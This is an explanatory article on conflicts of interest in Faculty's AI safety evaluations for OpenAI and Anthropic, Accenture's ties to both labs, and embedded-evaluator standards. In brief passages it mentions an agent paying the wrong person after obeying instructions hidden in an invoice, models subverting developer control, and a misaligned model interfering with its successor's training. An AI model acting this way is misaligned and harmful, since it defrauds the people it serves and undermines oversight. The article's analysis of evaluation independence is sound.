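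Deployment experience can also improve the tests. Ahmad and colleagues note that a model tested before release may lack some of the finished product's monitoring and enforcement, and that only the deployed system fully represents the safety of what people use. Integration partners work with deployed systems every day. They might, for example, see an AI agent pay the wrong person because it followed instructions hidden in an invoice. A tester who only chats with the model would never see that, because the failure depends on the agent's access to the company's inbox and bank account. Anthropic gave a similar reason for working with Accenture, saying it expects the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI to inform the testing.

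This argument is weaker for the most severe misuse. Faculty is unlikely to learn much about the danger of biological weapons from retailers and drug companies, because they don't use their chatbots for that purpose. SecureBio's biologists are a better source. The argument is plausible for more ordinary failures, but there is no known published example of a Faculty customer project that led to a new test for a lab.

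Ahmad and colleagues warn that red-teamers with outside interests may gain an unfair business advantage from seeing new models early. An integration partner that knows what an unreleased model can do could start planning products and sales around it before its competitors, even if it never reveals anything confidential.

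## Can Faculty independently test labs it does business with?

Faculty can do useful tests for a lab that it or its owner also does business with, but outsiders have little way of knowing whether the business affects the results. No published evidence shows that Faculty has softened or withheld a finding to please a client, but this is only mildly reassuring because Faculty has published so little about what it found.

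### How business ties can affect honest testing

An evaluator has a conflict of interest if a financial or other stake could sway its choice of tests, its findings or its reporting, even if everyone involved is honest.

No evaluator has time to test everything. Suppose Faculty has six weeks with a new model. It could test the model on biology questions, which the lab already expects to be a problem, or test whether the lab's own staff can get around the lab's monitoring. Either choice would be reasonable, but bad results on monitoring would embarrass the lab more. A Faculty manager who hopes for another contract might sincerely come to believe that biology is more urgent.

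A report's wording can also be biased. If a model gives dangerous help in two of 1,000 conversations, Faculty could write that the safeguards held 99.8% of the time, or that it twice obtained instructions an attacker could use. Both statements would be accurate, but the first would make the model seem safer.

Labs have good reason to keep some findings confidential, since attackers could copy a method that gets past the safeguards. But a confidentiality agreement may also cover findings that are merely embarrassing. To publish those, the evaluator would have to argue with its client, and a firm that does other business with the lab has more to lose by arguing.

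A lab can put pressure on an evaluator without threatening it, because the evaluator knows it might lose the next contract, or access to the next model, if it writes a harsh report. The pressure may be fairly direct at Faculty, since it has advertised for a manager who would both oversee safety tests and win new work.

It is hard to check whether any of this affected Faculty's work on o1, because nobody outside the two companies can compare Faculty's findings with what OpenAI published.

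### The Guardian's report and Faculty's reply

Critics raised the problem well before the Anthropic agreement. Jolly (2025), in the Guardian story *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech*, described Faculty as a consultancy that focuses on reselling AI models, "notably from OpenAI", and advising on their use. The online version, *British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones*, gave more detail on Faculty's testing for the UK's AI Security Institute. In November 2024 the institute hired Faculty to survey how people use language models for crime and other harmful purposes. The institute said the contractor would be "a significant strategic collaborator" of its safeguards team.

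A company that earned money from OpenAI's models was therefore advising a government body that tests them. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, told the Guardian that companies like Faculty had "questions to answer" about how they keep their advice to the institute unbiased. He also asked how they avoid exploiting what they learn there in their other work. Natalie Bennett, a Green party peer, objected that a single company was "doing both roles at the same time". Politico had reported similar concerns earlier.

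The government had previously said that Faculty was "not conflicted through the development of their own model". That is true, but a company that resells a model can also have a stake in its success. A Faculty spokesperson said that governments and model developers trusted the company because of its decade of work on AI safety, and that it had "rigorous ethical policies and internal processes". Faculty did not say which companies' models it had tested. Its published reply doesn't explain how it keeps testing separate from sales, though most of the story was about drones and Faculty may have been answering questions about those.

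Faculty does not seem to have suffered from the coverage. When Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, asked Faculty's Andrew van der Lem about concerns over the company's military work, he said lots of people had "treated it as an advert".

Two parties with a stake in Faculty were more open about it. The Guardian told readers that its owner, the Scott Trust, had invested in a fund that held a minority share of Faculty. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's AI adviser, also owned shares in the company but had sold them by late February 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024).

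### The agreement with Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the development of frontier models and give independent evaluators more access. Six days later, Anthropic announced that Accenture would provide embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with access comparable to an employee's, and that Faculty would lead the work. Faculty is to red-team Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment by looking for signs that a model is acting against its developers' intentions.

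The role of embedded evaluator is much bigger than the one Faculty had on o1. Embedded evaluators are supposed to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to staff. Anthropic expects them to check whether it is keeping its safety commitments and says they can also report incidents.

Anthropic will pay Faculty for the evaluation, separately from the $1 billion or more that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture presumably hopes to earn back its investment by selling evaluations, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the labs that would buy them. The arrangement is not exclusive, and according to Reuters's *Anthropic and Accenture to partner in frontier AI models evaluation* (2026), both companies plan to do similar work with others.

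The fee is undisclosed, as are the length of the contract, the number of evaluators, the models they will test, and who decides what they can publish. Anthropic said in its announcement that many details were still being worked out and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

It is unclear whether Faculty has started work inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to METR, which also tested o1, and that METR would publish its results. It said Anthropic was also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, Faculty's partner on ARES. No findings from Faculty's work inside Anthropic have surfaced since.

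### Accenture's other business with the labs

Nine months before the evaluation agreement, Anthropic and Accenture announced a multi-year commercial partnership (Anthropic, 2025). They formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with its own teams and sales strategy, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which Amodei called the tool's largest deployment ever. The companies also agreed to sell a joint product to heads of IT and to invest together in a centre for designing new products. The deal made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest business customers, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*.

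Accenture being a large customer might help Faculty. Anthropic would not want to lose Accenture's business, so it may be more willing to hear bad news from Accenture's evaluators than from a small firm. The sales partnership is the bigger problem, because Accenture makes money when its clients adopt Claude. A public report that Claude is dangerous could put those clients off, even if Anthropic took it well.

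Accenture also sells OpenAI's products. It announced a partnership with OpenAI a few days before its similar one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), and in February 2026 it joined OpenAI's Frontier Alliances, the multi-year partnerships with large consultancies. A damaging report on Claude might therefore send some of Accenture's clients to another product it sells. Accenture's interests in the two labs don't necessarily cancel out, since one lab's business may be worth more to it than the other's.

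The two partnerships also make confidentiality harder to maintain. Faculty's evaluators may learn what Anthropic's unreleased models can do, which would be valuable to colleagues planning projects with OpenAI. Accenture would need a strict barrier between the two groups, but it is unclear whether one exists.

Faculty was a much smaller company when it tested o1. It had sales of £32 million and a loss of £4.4 million in the year to March 2024, so losing OpenAI's goodwill could have hurt it badly. Accenture can more easily afford to lose an evaluation contract, but it has much more business of other kinds with the labs to protect.

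### Faculty against the evaluators' conditions

On the day Anthropic announced the agreement, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how labs should use embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The table applies seven of the letter's conditions to Faculty's work for OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison is a little unfair to the o1 work, since Faculty was not an embedded evaluator in 2024 and nobody had proposed these conditions to it.

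| Condition | OpenAI, for o1 in 2024 | Anthropic, since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The lab does not own or govern the evaluator | Met, as far as anyone has disclosed | Met; Accenture owns Faculty |
| The evaluator has no other significant business with the lab | Unmet; Faculty was an integration partner, though the size of the business is undisclosed | Unmet; Accenture uses and sells Claude |
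| Pay does not depend on the findings | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| The evaluator has full editorial control | Undisclosed; OpenAI wrote the only public account | Undisclosed |
| The evaluator is open about its methods, findings, access and terms | Unmet; OpenAI described the access in general terms, but Faculty's methods and findings are unpublished | Unmet so far; the detailed terms are unpublished |
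| The lab cannot retaliate over unwelcome findings | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Unmet; Faculty tested early versions from outside | Undisclosed; Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's" |

Most of the undisclosed conditions may be met. Anthropic and Accenture might have agreed on a fixed fee, full editorial control and funding that continues after a bad report, and they could show this by publishing the contract. But no evaluation contract can meet the condition on other business while Accenture keeps its Claude practice.

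Anthropic uses a looser test. In its October update, it wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could plausibly meet the financial condition, since it is a huge company with many other clients. Its operational independence is more debatable if tens of thousands of its developers use Claude Code every day. Whether Accenture holds Anthropic shares is unconfirmed.

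Some signatories also have an interest in the matter. They include staff of METR, SecureBio and the nonprofit AI research lab Transluce, which all evaluate models. A rule against other commercial business would exclude a consultancy like Accenture and leave more of the work for organisations like theirs. They signed in a personal capacity, and the rule may still be a good one.

The letter also recommends AEF-1, the forum's more detailed standard for third-party evaluations. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters. AEF-1 bars the lab from having "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts. Faculty might be able to comply with those two clauses by disclosing Accenture's business with Anthropic in its reports, without Accenture giving up that business.

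### The case for using Faculty anyway

Anthropic concedes part of the criticism, saying there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or from government, but is paying directly because neither source exists yet. A pooled fund would make an evaluator's income less dependent on one lab's approval. But Accenture would still earn money from selling Claude, so Faculty's main conflict would remain even under Anthropic's preferred system.

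Using several evaluators would help more. If METR and Faculty examined the same model and only METR reported a serious problem, readers would have reason to ask Faculty why it hadn't. This works only if both can publish and their assignments overlap. If Anthropic gave each evaluator a different part of the job, nobody could check one's findings against the other's.

The best argument for the arrangement is the access it gives evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late for some dangers. A lab may already have used the model internally for months, and a misaligned model could interfere with the training of its successor. Risks also depend on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of the model, which a tester can't learn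 by chatting with the model. An evaluator with a conflict of interest who can see all this may find more than an independent one who can't. But outsiders are less able to check an embedded evaluator's work, so its independence matters more.

Commercial firms may not be the only evaluators with conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the forum's nonprofit members are also entangled with the industry. Billionaires who invest in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and worked for a philanthropic fund before co-founding Guidelight, a standards organisation. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust an oil-industry watchdog with similar ties to BP and Shell.

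In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) writes that AEF-1 includes a question about whether evaluators currently work for the lab, but not about whether they recently left it or are discussing a job there. When METR assessed Anthropic in 2026, one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR could still truthfully answer "No" to the question about current employment. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 has no remedy for an evaluator's fear of losing future access.

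These criticisms are fair, but they don't make METR's position equivalent to Faculty's. A charity's donor may own shares in a lab, whereas Faculty's parent company directly sells the lab's product. Bak-Coleman also learned about the job talks from METR's own disclosures. Faculty has published nothing comparable about the people who tested o1, so critics have no similar starting point for examining their ties.

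Medical guidelines offer a middle course between banning conflicts of interest and only disclosing them. Bak-Coleman cites American heart associations that let an expert with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, Faculty could run tests and contribute Accenture's knowledge of business use, while an evaluator without a sales partnership decides what the results mean for safety.

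### OpenAI's choice of assessors

OpenAI did not choose Faculty when it set up its own embedded assessments two months later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI gave no known reason for leaving Faculty out, but it may have preferred groups that specialise in alignment, the focus of this first phase.

More is public about these assessments than about Faculty's work at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the publication terms, under which Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but "not simply because a finding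 is unfavorable", and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

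Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has a less independent role. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the job looks a lot like contract work. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, also invested in Goodfire in 2025. OpenAI's protocols do include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that access in the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman pledged in September. Assessors get only the internal resources that OpenAI agrees each evaluation needs. Anthropic has promised Faculty broader access, but the terms are unpublished, so we can't tell whether Faculty could report it if the access fell short of that promise.
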